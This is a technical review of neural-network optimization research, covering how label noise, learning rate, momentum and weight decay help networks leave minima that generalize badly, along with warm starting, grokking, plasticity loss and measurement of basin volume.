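3. After some time, the network has moved so far that the original curvatures no longer apply. The argument then starts again from a new reference point. Each round lowers $\tilde L$ by at least a fixed amount, which can happen only a limited number of times before the network comes close to a stationary point of $\tilde L$, where the gradient of $\tilde L$ is close to zero.

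When $\lambda$ is tiny, *every* minimum of $L$ is almost a stationary point of $L+\lambda R$, so a proof that training comes close to such a point would be a weak guarantee. Damian and colleagues therefore divide by $\lambda$ and prove that the network comes near a point where the gradient of $L/\lambda + R$ has norm at most $\varepsilon$. The number of steps is polynomial, but even in a favourable case the bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, so it can't be used to estimate practical training times.

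The theorem extends two earlier results. Blanc and colleagues had found the small-step regularizer, written as the average of $\lVert\nabla f_i\rVert^2$ over the training set, which equals the Hessian trace at an exact fit. They proved that label-noise SGD moves away from an exact fit unless it is a local minimum of the regularizer among all exact fits. But their proof covers only a distance of about $\eta^{0.4}$, for learning rates so small that the predictions barely change.

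Their experiments showed larger effects than the proof could explain. They trained a small ReLU network on 12 points along a line. Without label noise, five random starts led to five different curves through the points, while with label noise, ten random starts led to simple, nearly piecewise straight curves. In a second experiment, they tried to recover a 100 by 100 matrix from a limited number of measurements. Training error quickly reached zero with or without label noise. Test error stayed high without label noise but fell to zero with it, over a time proportional to $1/\eta^2$, as the $ab$ example would suggest.

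*Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves a stronger result for a narrower problem. The model predicts $\sum_j v_j^2x_j$, and only $r$ of the coefficients in the true rule are nonzero. With roughly $r^2$ training examples, label-noise SGD finds the true rule from an arbitrarily large initialization, from which gradient descent without noise would train in the lazy regime and generalize badly.

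Label noise has this effect because it changes each weight $v_j$ in proportion to $v_j$ itself. If it multiplies a weight by 1.1 on one step and by 0.9 on the next, the two steps together multiply the weight by 0.99, so the weight slowly shrinks. The gradient restores the weights needed to fit the data, and the others approach zero. Gaussian noise of the same size in every weight doesn't have this effect, and HaoChen's team proved that it can fail even when all the true coefficients are zero.

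The same contrast appeared in VGG19 trained on CIFAR-100. Large batches gave worse results than small ones. Adding label noise to large-batch training closed the gap, improving results by around 15%, while the best level of Gaussian noise improved them by only about 2%.

Damian and colleagues cover far more models than this, including deep networks with smooth units, but they guarantee only that training reaches a stationary point of $\tilde L$. That point may not be the flattest minimum, and the network there may not generalize well.

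### The escape experiment

To test the theorem, Damian and colleagues prepared two networks with 100% training accuracy and poor test accuracy. Both were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, with group normalization instead of batch normalization so that each image's gradient would not depend on the other images in the batch.

- The first network came from gradient descent on the full training set, with momentum, for 2,000 epochs. Its test accuracy was 76%.
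- The second came from the method of Liu and colleagues, with ten masked copies of each image. It trained for 300 epochs on the random labels and 1,000 on the correct ones, which left it at 48%.

The correct-label training used label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class below 1. A network can match these targets with finite weights, so cross-entropy no longer makes the weights drift endlessly. With two classes and a flip probability of 0.2, the loss is lowest when the correct class's score exceeds the other's by $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. Mini-batch SGD on the smoothed labels would stop once the network matched them exactly.

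The researchers then replaced the fixed smoothed labels with random flips at a rate of 0.2, which leaves the average loss unchanged but adds noise. They trained for another 1,000 epochs (about 195,000 steps) with batches of 256 and without weight decay or data augmentation. The learning rate rose from zero over the first 300 epochs and then stayed constant. They tried several maximum learning rates.

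From the 76% start, the network reached the test accuracy that mini-batch SGD reaches from a random start, and from the 48% start it came within 1% of that baseline. These are medians over three runs. Consistent with the theorem, test accuracy rose as the Hessian trace fell, and higher learning rates had a stronger effect. Momentum of 0.9 improved the results further, probably because it multiplies $\lambda$ by $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

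This is good evidence that a network can leave a bad minimum without weight decay or augmentation. It does not show that plain SGD can do so, since label flipping is itself an addition to training. It is also unclear how much the noise alone contributed, because the 48% network had settled at a learning rate of 0.01 and some of the later runs may have left its minimum because their steps were larger. Running the same learning rates from the same minimum with fixed smoothed labels would separate the effect of the noise from that of the larger steps.

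### Steps too large for a sharp minimum

A loss with a single parameter shows why step size matters even without noise. If the loss is $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$, one step of gradient descent gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta h)\,\theta.$$

The parameter approaches the minimum if the learning rate $\eta$ and the curvature $h$ satisfy $\eta h < 2$. If $\eta h > 2$, each step overshoots by more than the last. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can therefore settle at a minimum with curvature 15 but not at one with curvature 25, unless it lands there exactly.

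In the $ab$ network, this limits the imbalance. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (2025) cites an earlier result that the final imbalance, $|a^2-b^2|$, is approximately the smaller of its starting value and $2/\eta$. If the imbalance starts at 100, a learning rate of 0.1 reduces it to about 20, while a rate of 0.01 leaves it near 100. Large steps rule out the sharpest minima but don't distinguish among those below the limit, whereas label noise would keep reducing the imbalance towards zero.

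Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich (2022), in *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, turned this idea into a theorem about escape. They consider a loss with a sharp bad minimum surrounded by a smoother region that slopes towards a good one. Let $\mu^\dagger$ measure the curvature at the bad minimum, $L$ the maximum curvature of the surrounding region, and $\mu_\star$ how strongly that region slopes towards the good minimum. If the two minima are far enough apart, gradient descent from a random start reaches the good one with probability 1 for any learning rate in the range

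$$\frac{2}{\mu^\dagger} < \eta \le \frac{\mu_\star}{L^2}.$$

For $\mu^\dagger = 10$, $L = 1$ and $\mu_\star = 0.5$, learning rates between 0.2 and 0.5 satisfy the theorem's condition. If $\mu^\dagger$ were 4 or less, no learning rate would satisfy it, so the theorem applies only when the bad minimum is much sharper than its surroundings. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent that starts near the bad minimum stays there.

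The researchers also tested whether larger steps help only because they amplify the noise of small batches. They trained a ResNet-18 without batch normalization on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.01, and again at 0.001 with ten consecutive steps on each batch. Ten small steps on one batch move the network about as far in that batch's direction as one large step, so the noise is roughly the same. The network trained with repeated steps did worse than the one trained at 0.01, but better than a third network trained normally at 0.001 for ten times as many epochs.

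In a further experiment, Mohtashami and colleagues removed the noise. They trained a network at a learning rate of 0.001 for 20 epochs to bring it near a minimum, then switched to gradient descent on the full training set. At 0.001, the network continued towards that minimum. At 0.01, the loss rose sharply, then the network moved in a different direction and kept going that way even when the researchers lowered the rate back to 0.001 after 400 steps. This shows that larger steps can change where training ends, but the researchers leave open whether the new minimum generalizes better.

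Two newer papers also separate step size from noise. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) gives a one-parameter example in which gradient descent with a large learning rate escapes from a sharp minimum and settles in a broader, lower one. *Taking a Big Step* (2025) studies denoising score matching, which trains image generators by having them remove noise from pictures. The global minimum of its training loss is the bad solution, because a model there has memorized its training data. The paper proves that training cannot converge to this minimum above a certain learning rate, even when the gradient estimates contain no noise.

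### How large the steps should be

*Flatland* (2026) notes that researchers use "large" inconsistently for learning rates. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues measured which rates help in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024). They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at a constant rate, keeping the length of the weights fixed so that the effective step size could not drift. They then lowered the rate or averaged the weights from several points in training.

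At low learning rates the network converged to a minimum, at intermediate rates the loss levelled off without converging, and at very high rates the accuracy was no better than guessing. The best final networks came from starting in a narrow range just above the highest rate that converged. They did better than networks trained at any constant rate that converged, and the choice of the later, lower rate made little difference. Starting at higher intermediate rates lost this advantage, though lowering the rate gradually could restore it.

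Lobacheva, Pockonechnyy and colleagues (2023) reported the same pattern a year earlier in *Large Learning Rates Improve Generalization*. They also checked it in an ordinary ResNet-18 trained with momentum, weight decay and augmentation, where the best runs reached about 95% test accuracy.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues also let a network converge at a very low learning rate and then raised the rate considerably. The network left its minimum for a better one and ended up about as accurate as a network trained from scratch at the higher rate. Training had begun from random weights, so the result makes a similar escape plausible for a network first trained on random labels, but does not demonstrate it.

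### Regularization or step size in the random-label experiments

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, networks first trained on random labels recovered almost fully with momentum alone. Momentum can make the steps ten times as large, so larger steps could be causing the effect usually credited to regularization.

But momentum isn't equivalent to a tenfold learning rate near a sharp minimum, where successive gradients point in opposite directions and partly cancel. In the momentum version of Damian and colleagues' theorem, the largest stable curvature is $2(1+\beta)/\eta$, where $\beta$ is the momentum and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

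| Setting | Movement under a steady gradient | Strength $\lambda$ of label-noise regularization | Largest stable curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.1, no momentum | 1× | 1× | 20 |
| Learning rate 0.1, momentum 0.9 | 10× | 10× | 38 |
| Learning rate 1, no momentum | 10× | 10× | 2 |

Gradient descent can settle in minima almost twice as sharp with momentum as without it, so overshooting at sharp minima probably doesn't explain the recovery. Momentum is more likely to help by moving the network further and strengthening the effect of noise while the network still makes errors.

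The published distances suggest why a factor of ten might matter. The fully recovered ResNet-18's weights ended 12.4 times their own length from the random-label start, so the random-label weights were 11.4 to 13.4 times as long as the recovered ones. Liu and colleagues also measured the distance from the recovered weights to the original random weights. It was 3.9 times the recovered length, so the original weights were 2.9 to 4.9 times as long as the recovered ones. The random-label weights were therefore about 2.3 to 4.6 times as long as the original ones.

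In layers with batch normalization, the relative effect of a step is inversely proportional to the square of the weights' length. If all layers grew in the same proportion, a learning rate of 0.1 was 5 to 21 times weaker at the random-label start than at a random start, equivalent to a rate between roughly 0.005 and 0.02. Momentum increases the step size about tenfold, which would roughly compensate. The estimate is rough because the distances are averages over five runs and the layers may have grown unequally. One test would be to shrink the random-label weights to their original length before the second phase and then use plain SGD. Another would be to keep momentum but lower the learning rate to 0.01, which cancels the tenfold increase.

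How long a network makes errors during training may matter too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, observed that SGD repeatedly leaves sharp valleys early in training and later stays in one basin. Stronger noise delays this confinement and makes a flat final minimum more likely. In the random-label experiments, plain SGD fitted the training set quickly, so it may have had little time to leave the region around its bad starting point. Data augmentation could help by making the data harder to fit. Blanc and colleagues suggest that when any data stays hard to fit for long enough, SGD may behave as it does with label noise.

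Explicit regularization is therefore enough for recovery but probably not necessary. The momentum result is the main evidence for this, and the weight lengths make a step-size explanation credible. Nobody has published the rescaled run, so the relative importance of the two is uncertain.

### Why the noise does not always favour good minima

The theorem on label noise requires the network's outputs to vary smoothly with its parameters, which rules out the ReLU units used in standard ResNets. The learning rate must stay below 2 divided by a bound on the curvature, so the theorem does not cover overshooting. Training must also start close to a point of very low loss, a condition that wide enough networks meet when they train lazily.

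A more basic limit is that the noise from random batches differs from label noise. At an exact fit, the covariance of label noise is proportional to the Hessian, which gives the regularizer its simple form. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) measured the noise of ordinary SGD in fully connected layers. The noise variance grew as a power of the curvature. The exponent was about 1 for squared loss and higher, up to 2, for cross-entropy. With an exponent of 2, a direction with ten times the curvature has a hundred times the noise variance.

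For some losses, no fixed regularizer can describe mini-batch SGD. Damian and colleagues constructed a six-parameter loss on which SGD travels around a circle indefinitely. At each point on the circle, the noise is concentrated in a direction whose curvature decreases as the network moves a little further around, so SGD keeps moving.

Even fresh label noise doesn't always lead to flat minima. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) solved a model exactly and found that SGD tends toward solutions where the gradient fluctuates least from batch to batch. These solutions are flat only if the label noise is equally strong in all output dimensions; otherwise, SGD can converge to arbitrarily sharp ones. They reproduced the main effect in several kinds of network, including transformers.

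Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025), in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, also emphasize gradient fluctuations. They built two-parameter training losses by averaging 30 randomly drawn functions, so that an unlucky draw could create a misleading minimum. In one example, the misleading minimum was wider and deeper than the good one, but SGD still ended in the good one, where the functions agreed more closely. Over 100 runs, the average test loss was 5.3 for SGD and between 11 and 14 for gradient descent, whether or not Gaussian noise was added. SGD's tendency to settle where the functions agree cannot favor one exact fit over another, however, so it can only help before training reaches one.

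A flat minimum can also be the wrong one. In the diagonal linear network whose single training example has input $(1,2)$ and label 2, the coefficients $\beta = (2,0)$ and $\beta = (0,1)$ both fit exactly. The Hessian trace is 8 at the first and 16 at the second, so label noise favours $(2,0)$ even if the true rule is $(0,1)$. HaoChen's team avoided this problem by assuming many examples whose inputs all have the same typical size, so that the trace depends only on the sum of the coefficients.

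In real training, too high a learning rate can also make the network flat but inaccurate. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports that raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 lowered a measure of sharpness but cut test accuracy from 80.7% to 60.9%. Fan and colleagues found sharp minima that generalize better than the flattest ones, although gradient descent is unlikely to reach them.

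Recent theory gives more specific reasons why label noise still often helps. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) shows that the noise makes the second layer oscillate, which gradually shrinks the weights and moves the network from lazy to rich training. If a network has a bad start with large weights, this would remove one reason plain SGD stays close to that start. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) proves that label noise helps in two-class problems where the useful signal is weak compared with the noise in the inputs. The effect also depends on the optimizer. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) derives a regularizer for Adam under label noise that favours sparse solutions more strongly than the one for SGD.

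## Do bad minima turn up in training that nobody has sabotaged?

Yes, but the damage is usually small or temporary. A network that trains on half its data and then on all of it can end up with test accuracy a few points lower than one trained on all the data from the start. Small networks trained on arithmetic can fit their training set perfectly, do no better than guessing on everything else, and generalize only many thousands of steps later. Very large initial weights can do lasting harm comparable to that of training on random labels first, but practitioners rarely use them.

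### Warm starting

A company that collects new data every day would rather update yesterday's network than train a new one. Practitioners call this a warm start. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested it in a simple case. They split a training set into two random halves, trained a network to convergence on one half, and then trained it on both. All the labels were correct. For comparison, they trained a second network on all the data, starting from random weights.

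They used a constant learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, without data augmentation, and measured accuracy on held-out images:

| Network and optimizer | Data | Fresh start (%) | Warm start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-18, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| ResNet-18, Adam | CIFAR-100 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| ResNet-18, Adam | SVHN | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Three-layer network, Adam | SVHN | 76.7 | 69.4 |
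| Logistic regression, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 40.5 | 39.6 |

On CIFAR-10, ResNets fitted the training set perfectly whether they started from random weights or from weights already trained on half of the data. A few epochs on that first half were enough to lower the final test accuracy, and the gap between the two starts grew when the first portion of data was smaller. Logistic regression lost less than a point of test accuracy from starting with pretrained weights, because its loss is convex and so has no separate bad minimum to get stuck in.

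Even the fresh start reached only 56.2%, whereas plain SGD takes ResNet-18 to about 85% accuracy on a standard schedule that begins at a learning rate of 0.1. The training sets differ somewhat in size, but the small constant learning rate probably lowered this network's accuracy far more than the warm start did.

Ash and Adams tried larger learning rates and smaller batches. Some of the warm-started networks generalized as well as fresh ones, but they took just as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with the weights they started from. They generalized well only after losing most of the effect of the first round of training.

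Weight decay did not close the gap either. At strengths from 0.0001 to 0.01, warm-started networks stayed 4 to 5 points behind. This is a weak test, because at such a low learning rate even a strength of 0.01 shrinks a weight by only about 10% in 10,000 steps. A strength of 0.1 would shrink it by about 63% in the same time, but the gap at that strength was still 8.8 points (72.7% against 63.9%), although results varied a lot between runs.

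### Shrinking and perturbing the weights

Ash and Adams noticed that the new images produced much larger gradients than the images the network had already learned. Their remedy changes every weight once, before the second round begins:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow s\,\theta_i + p_i, \qquad 0 < s < 1,$$

where $p_i$ is a small random number. In a homogeneous network, shrinking the weights makes the predictions less confident without changing the predicted classes.

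Suppose a three-layer network with two classes has a margin of 10 on an image it has learned and −10 on a new image it gets wrong. Cross-entropy gives the new image's gradient about 22,000 times as much weight as the learned image's. With $s = 0.6$, the margins shrink by a factor of $0.6^3$ to 2.16 and −2.16, and the ratio falls to about 9, so both images can influence what the network learns next.

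In one experiment, researchers retrained a ResNet each time they added 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to its training data. When they multiplied the weights by $s = 0.6$ and added a little noise before each retraining, the network was as accurate as one trained from scratch each time, and it trained much faster. Shrinking only the last layer did not help. In the two-round experiment, noise without shrinking could nearly close the accuracy gap, but training then took 165 minutes, compared with 34 from scratch.

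The remedy may work partly by restoring larger steps, as well as by balancing gradients. In layers with batch normalization, shrinking the weights to 0.6 of their length makes each step's relative effect about 2.8 times as large. Momentum may also have restored larger steps after the random-label start.

### Loss of plasticity

Researchers now treat the warm-start problem as one form of loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn from new data. Another form is a failure to fit the new data at all. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained with standard methods gradually get worse at learning over long sequences of tasks, until they learn no better than a shallow network. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) attribute such failures to regions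 of parameter space that gradient descent can't leave. For example, two hidden units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so under plain gradient descent they stay identical and function as a single unit.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, tested whether modern networks fail to fit their training data or fit it but end up at bad global minima. They first trained four kinds of network on between 10% and 100% of an image collection, with up to half the labels replaced by random ones, and then on the full collection with correct labels. The networks reached nearly perfect training accuracy in the second round, but their test accuracy fell, and it fell further when the first round used less data or more random labels. Random labels in the first round lowered test accuracy even when both rounds used the full collection, as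 in the experiments by Liao's team.

Lee and colleagues then compared remedies in their hardest case, with 10% of the data and half the labels random. Four methods designed to keep networks trainable made them fit the training data faster but did not improve test accuracy. Weight decay and data augmentation helped, though a gap remained. Shrinking the weights most of the way back to their initial values worked best. None of the usual warning signs, such as large weights or inactive units, consistently tracked test accuracy.

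*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence for a step-size explanation. They trained convolutional networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full dataset for another 70. At the start of the second round they raised the learning rate again, and they kept rescaling the weights to their original length so that weight growth could not reduce the effect of each step. Final accuracy was then the same regardless of how much data the first round had used. Raising the learning rate without rescaling the weights worked less well, and the network's internal features changed less in the second round.

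The benefit from weight decay varies across studies. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeated the half-then-all experiment and found that most of the small warm-started models did better with weight decay than a fresh start did without it, but VGG-16 gained nothing. According to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), plasticity loss is a smaller problem when tasks change gradually, whereas most earlier experiments switched tasks abruptly.

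### Grokking

In some small problems, a network passes through a bad minimum on its way to a good one. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to fill in tables of mathematical operations. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where all results are whole numbers from 0 to 96. The table has $97 \times 96 = 9{,}312$ entries, and the network trained on half of them. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

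The network fitted the training half almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half stayed near chance, about 1%, until roughly step 100,000, and came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000. Power's team named this late jump grokking. Judged against its own later accuracy, the network was at a bad global minimum at step 10,000.

The amount of training data largely determines how long this stage lasts. For another table, which combines rearrangements of five objects, the median time to generalize rose by 40% to 50% with each percentage point cut from the training data as its share of the table fell from 30% to 25%. Over all five points, that makes the time to generalize five to eight times as long, while the time to fit the training set hardly changes. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rise together and the stage disappears.

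A network trained on the operation $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97 memorized its examples but had not generalized after 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the operation's table. A good solution exists, since a short formula gives every entry. This isn't strictly a bad global minimum, because ordinary training found nothing better. It is still one of the clearest cases of unmodified training stopping at memorization, at least within 100,000 steps.

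### What ends the memorizing stage

Weight decay is the usual explanation for grokking. In Power and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with it needed less than half as much data to generalise as they did with most other changes to training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explain the effect by plotting loss against the length of the weight vector. Training loss was typically L-shaped, high for very small weights and then flat near zero, while test loss was U-shaped, lowest at a moderate length. A network with large initial weights therefore fits the training data perfectly while its test loss is still high, and weight decay slowly shrinks the weights towards the length where test loss is lowest. They used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic tasks.

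For linear models, Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved this late stage exactly. Once the model fits its data, only weight decay still acts on whatever the training examples leave undetermined, as in the two-weight example. When decay is weak, the delay in steps is proportional to

$$\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda},$$

where $\beta$ is the momentum, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay strength. Kim also measured delays in modular addition that followed this scaling.

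*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) includes changes in the network's features, which the linear account leaves out. It covers homogeneous networks trained with squared loss. Weight decay prevents an exact fit and leaves small errors, which are largest for the parts of the task that the current features represent poorly.

Weight decay leaves larger errors on the parts of a task that the network's features support poorly. Suppose the output for one part is $\sqrt{\kappa}\,w$, where $\kappa$ measures how well the features support it, and the target is 1. Minimizing $\tfrac12(\sqrt{\kappa}\,w-1)^2 + \tfrac12\lambda w^2$ leaves an error of $\lambda/(\kappa+\lambda)$. For $\lambda = 0.01$, the error is about 1% when $\kappa = 1$ and 50% when $\kappa = 0.01$. These errors keep producing gradients that slowly change the features, moving the network from lazy to rich training, until it generalizes.

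The theory predicts that the time to generalize is inversely proportional to $\eta\lambda$, and that too much weight decay prevents the network from fitting the data at all. Both effects appeared in networks trained on modular addition across an 84 by 90 grid of learning rates and decay strengths. The theory is probably the best quantitative account so far of grokking *with* weight decay.

But grokking can happen without weight decay. The famous run on division used none, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves for a simplified model that delayed generalization can occur without it. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites an experiment on modular addition in which the weights grew while the network began to generalize, the opposite of what the weight-length explanation predicts.

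The division network may have escaped because of its optimizer, Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size. The steps therefore need not shrink as the loss approaches zero, so the weights can keep changing long after the network has memorized its examples. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) likewise attributes most of the apparent difference in speed between transformers and simpler networks to their optimizers and regularization.

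To test the role of step size, Lyle and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20% of an addition table and held the length of its weights roughly constant, so weight decay would have little effect. With a high enough learning rate, the network still generalized quickly and reliably. In a variant of the same network, raising the rate to 0.01 triggered grokking even after several hundred thousand steps of memorization, while a rate of 0.001 did not. A high learning rate wasn't always enough, though. When they added layer normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, the version with constant weight length failed to generalize until they applied weight decay to the normalization's scale parameters.

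A network can also lose a good solution after finding it. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that test accuracy dropped substantially when training continued long after grokking. In a simple fully connected network, weight decay reduced the drop.

### Large initial weights

Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020) used correct labels and plain SGD in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, and got the worst test accuracy of any of these cases. Their network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units, each outputting the sine of its weighted input. As they increased the spread $\sigma$ of the first layer's random initial weights, test accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN fell to chance while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

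This happens because large weights make the sine units' responses to different images unrelated. Mehta's team proved that the expected product of two images' hidden activations, averaged over the units, is at most $e^{-\sigma^2 d^2/2}$ in size, where $d$ is the distance between the images. For $d = 10$, this limit is 0.995 at $\sigma = 0.01$, 0.61 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and about $10^{-22}$ at $\sigma = 1$. At $\sigma = 1$, learning one photograph of a dog has almost no effect on the network's output for any other photograph, so the network works like a lookup table.

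With ordinary ReLU units, large initial weights did limited damage, and test accuracy levelled off above chance. Scaling a ReLU layer only scales its output, so Mehta and colleagues traced the harm to the loss. When a ten-class network's initial outputs are tiny, every class gets a probability of about 0.1, and training on any dog picture changes the outputs in the same direction. When the outputs are huge, training on a picture mainly lowers the output of whichever wrong class had the highest output under the random initial weights, so the pictures no longer reinforce one another. Dividing the outputs by a large enough constant before computing the probabilities should counteract this.

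Large scale isn't always harmful. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) found that fully connected networks usually generalized better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did better when their features changed. The study subtracts the network's initial output from its predictions, which removes the arbitrary answers that large random weights would otherwise contribute. This may be why large scale didn't harm its fully connected networks in the way Mehta's team saw.

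### How the damage compares with deliberate constructions

| Procedure | Good result (%) | Bad result (%) | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned ResNet-18, SVHN | 97.1 | 28.2 | Poison acts throughout training |
| Random-label start, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.8 | 56.0 | No recovery in 350 epochs of plain SGD |
| Warm start, ResNet-18 with SGD, CIFAR-10 | 56.2 | 51.7 | Gap remains at convergence |
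| Large initial weights, nine-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 58.6 | Gap remains after 5,000 epochs at a low learning rate |
| Large initial weights, sine units, CIFAR-10 | Varies with scale | About 10 | Runs stopped at a perfect fit |
| Grokking, division modulo 97 | Nearly 100 | About 1 | Recovery by about step 1,000,000 |

Warm starting reduces accuracy above chance by about a tenth, compared with almost two fifths for starting from weights trained on random labels. The nine-layer ResNet in the experiments by Das's team suffered lasting damage on that larger scale without any wrong labels. But the team deliberately gave it extreme initial weights, and enough weight decay nearly closed the gap.

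### Whether standard recipes prevent the problem

The Kim formula may explain why image classifiers don't usually show a long memorizing stage. A common recipe, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005, gives a time scale of 2,000 steps, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10. With the same weight decay, a learning rate of 0.001 and no momentum, the time scale is 2,000,000 steps, or more than 5,000 epochs. These estimates are rough because the formula comes from linear models, but they differ by a factor of a thousand. Under the common recipe, weight decay can remove leftovers from a bad start while the learning rate is still high.

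*Revisiting Warm-Start Training* criticizes earlier experiments for omitting standard practices such as data augmentation. With those practices, it found that warm starting did not hurt generalization in networks trained from scratch, fine-tuned networks or foundation models. Lee's team did find a generalization gap despite augmentation, but half the first-round labels were random and only a tenth of the data was available. The two results are compatible if augmentation can repair the mild damage from correctly labelled data but not all the damage from wrong labels.

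Bad minima therefore seem to matter little when someone trains an image classifier once, on a fixed dataset, with a standard recipe. The risk is greater when new data arrive after the learning rate has fallen. Continuing at the low rate resembles the original warm-start experiment, and Lyle's results suggest raising the rate again before training on the new data.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, is harder to protect because the data change as the system improves. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that temporary changes in the data early in training can permanently harm generalization. They improved results by repeatedly transferring what the system had learned to a freshly initialized network. Lyle and colleagues got large gains on several Atari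 games by repeatedly raising the learning rate early in training and then keeping it low, although high rates sometimes made training unstable. Early training can do lasting damage in these systems too, although they are not at bad global minima in the strict sense because they have no fixed training set to fit perfectly.

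## How do bad minima differ from good ones in the loss landscape?

Deliberately built bad minima are usually sharper than good ones. The training loss rises faster as the parameters move away from them, so the low-loss region (the basin) around them is smaller, sometimes by thousands of orders of magnitude. But a sharp minimum is not necessarily bad. Networks trained on more correctly labelled data generalize better, even though their minima are often sharper too.

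### Measuring curvature

Wu and colleagues measured sharpness with the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures of the training loss. Moving a distance $r$ from the minimum in a direction of curvature $h$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 hr^2$, so the loss rises by $\varepsilon$ at a distance of about $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/h}$. For a rise of 0.1, that distance is 0.14 if the curvature is 10 and 0.045 if it is 100.

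In $n$ dimensions, these distances are the half-axes of an ellipsoid, and its volume is proportional to their product. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log V = C - \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log h_i,$$

where $C$ depends only on $n$ and $\varepsilon$. We can't apply this formula to a whole network, because most of the eigenvalues are close to zero and some are slightly negative, since training stops before it reaches an exact minimum. Wu's team therefore added up the logarithms of only the $k$ largest eigenvalues. The larger this sum, the smaller the basin.

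Even this takes too much computation for ResNet-32, whose Hessian has about 250 billion entries. For that network they estimated the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which doesn't require the full matrix. Multiplying the Hessian by a random Gaussian vector gives a vector whose average squared length equals that sum. They approximated the product from two gradients, one computed on each side of the minimum, and averaged the squared lengths over 100 random vectors.

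Wu's team also proved a link between curvature and the complexity of the function a two-layer network computes, measured by how steeply the output changes, on average, as the input changes. When the network fits its training data closely, a bound on this steepness depends, apart from sampling error, only on the size of the first-layer weights and the curvature with respect to the hidden units' constant terms. A network that computes a complicated function must therefore have large first-layer weights or be at a sharp minimum. But a simple function could also be at a sharp minimum, so the bound doesn't establish the team's conclusion that simple functions lie in flat regions.

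### From curvature to volume

Huang and colleagues measured the basin directly, without assuming that it is an ellipsoid. They chose a random direction, moved away from the minimum until the training loss passed 0.1, and recorded the distance $r$. After repeating this for 3,000 directions, they estimated the volume as

$$V = \omega_n\,\mathbb{E}\left[r^n\right], \qquad \omega_n = \frac{\pi^{n/2}}{\Gamma(1+n/2)},$$

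where $\omega_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

The exponent $n$ turns small differences in width into enormous differences in volume. Suppose a network has 270,000 parameters, about as many as the small ResNet-18 that Huang's team trained on CIFAR-10. If one basin is 1% narrower than another in every direction, the two would look almost identical in a plot, but the narrower one's volume would be smaller by a factor of $0.99^{-270{,}000}$, or about $10^{1180}$.

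Ordinary volume can also be infinite. In a collection of small handwritten digits, some pixels are blank in every image, so the weights attached to them can take any value without affecting the loss. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring volume under the Gaussian distribution used to initialize the weights. The local volume is then the probability that a random initialization lands in the region around the trained network, so it can't exceed 1.

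Suppose a weight's initial value has a standard deviation of 1. A weight that can take any value contributes a factor of 1 to the probability. A weight that has to stay within 0.1 of zero contributes a factor of 0.08, and one that has to stay within 0.1 of 2 contributes 0.011. A network can therefore have a small local volume because its basin is narrow or because its weights are large.

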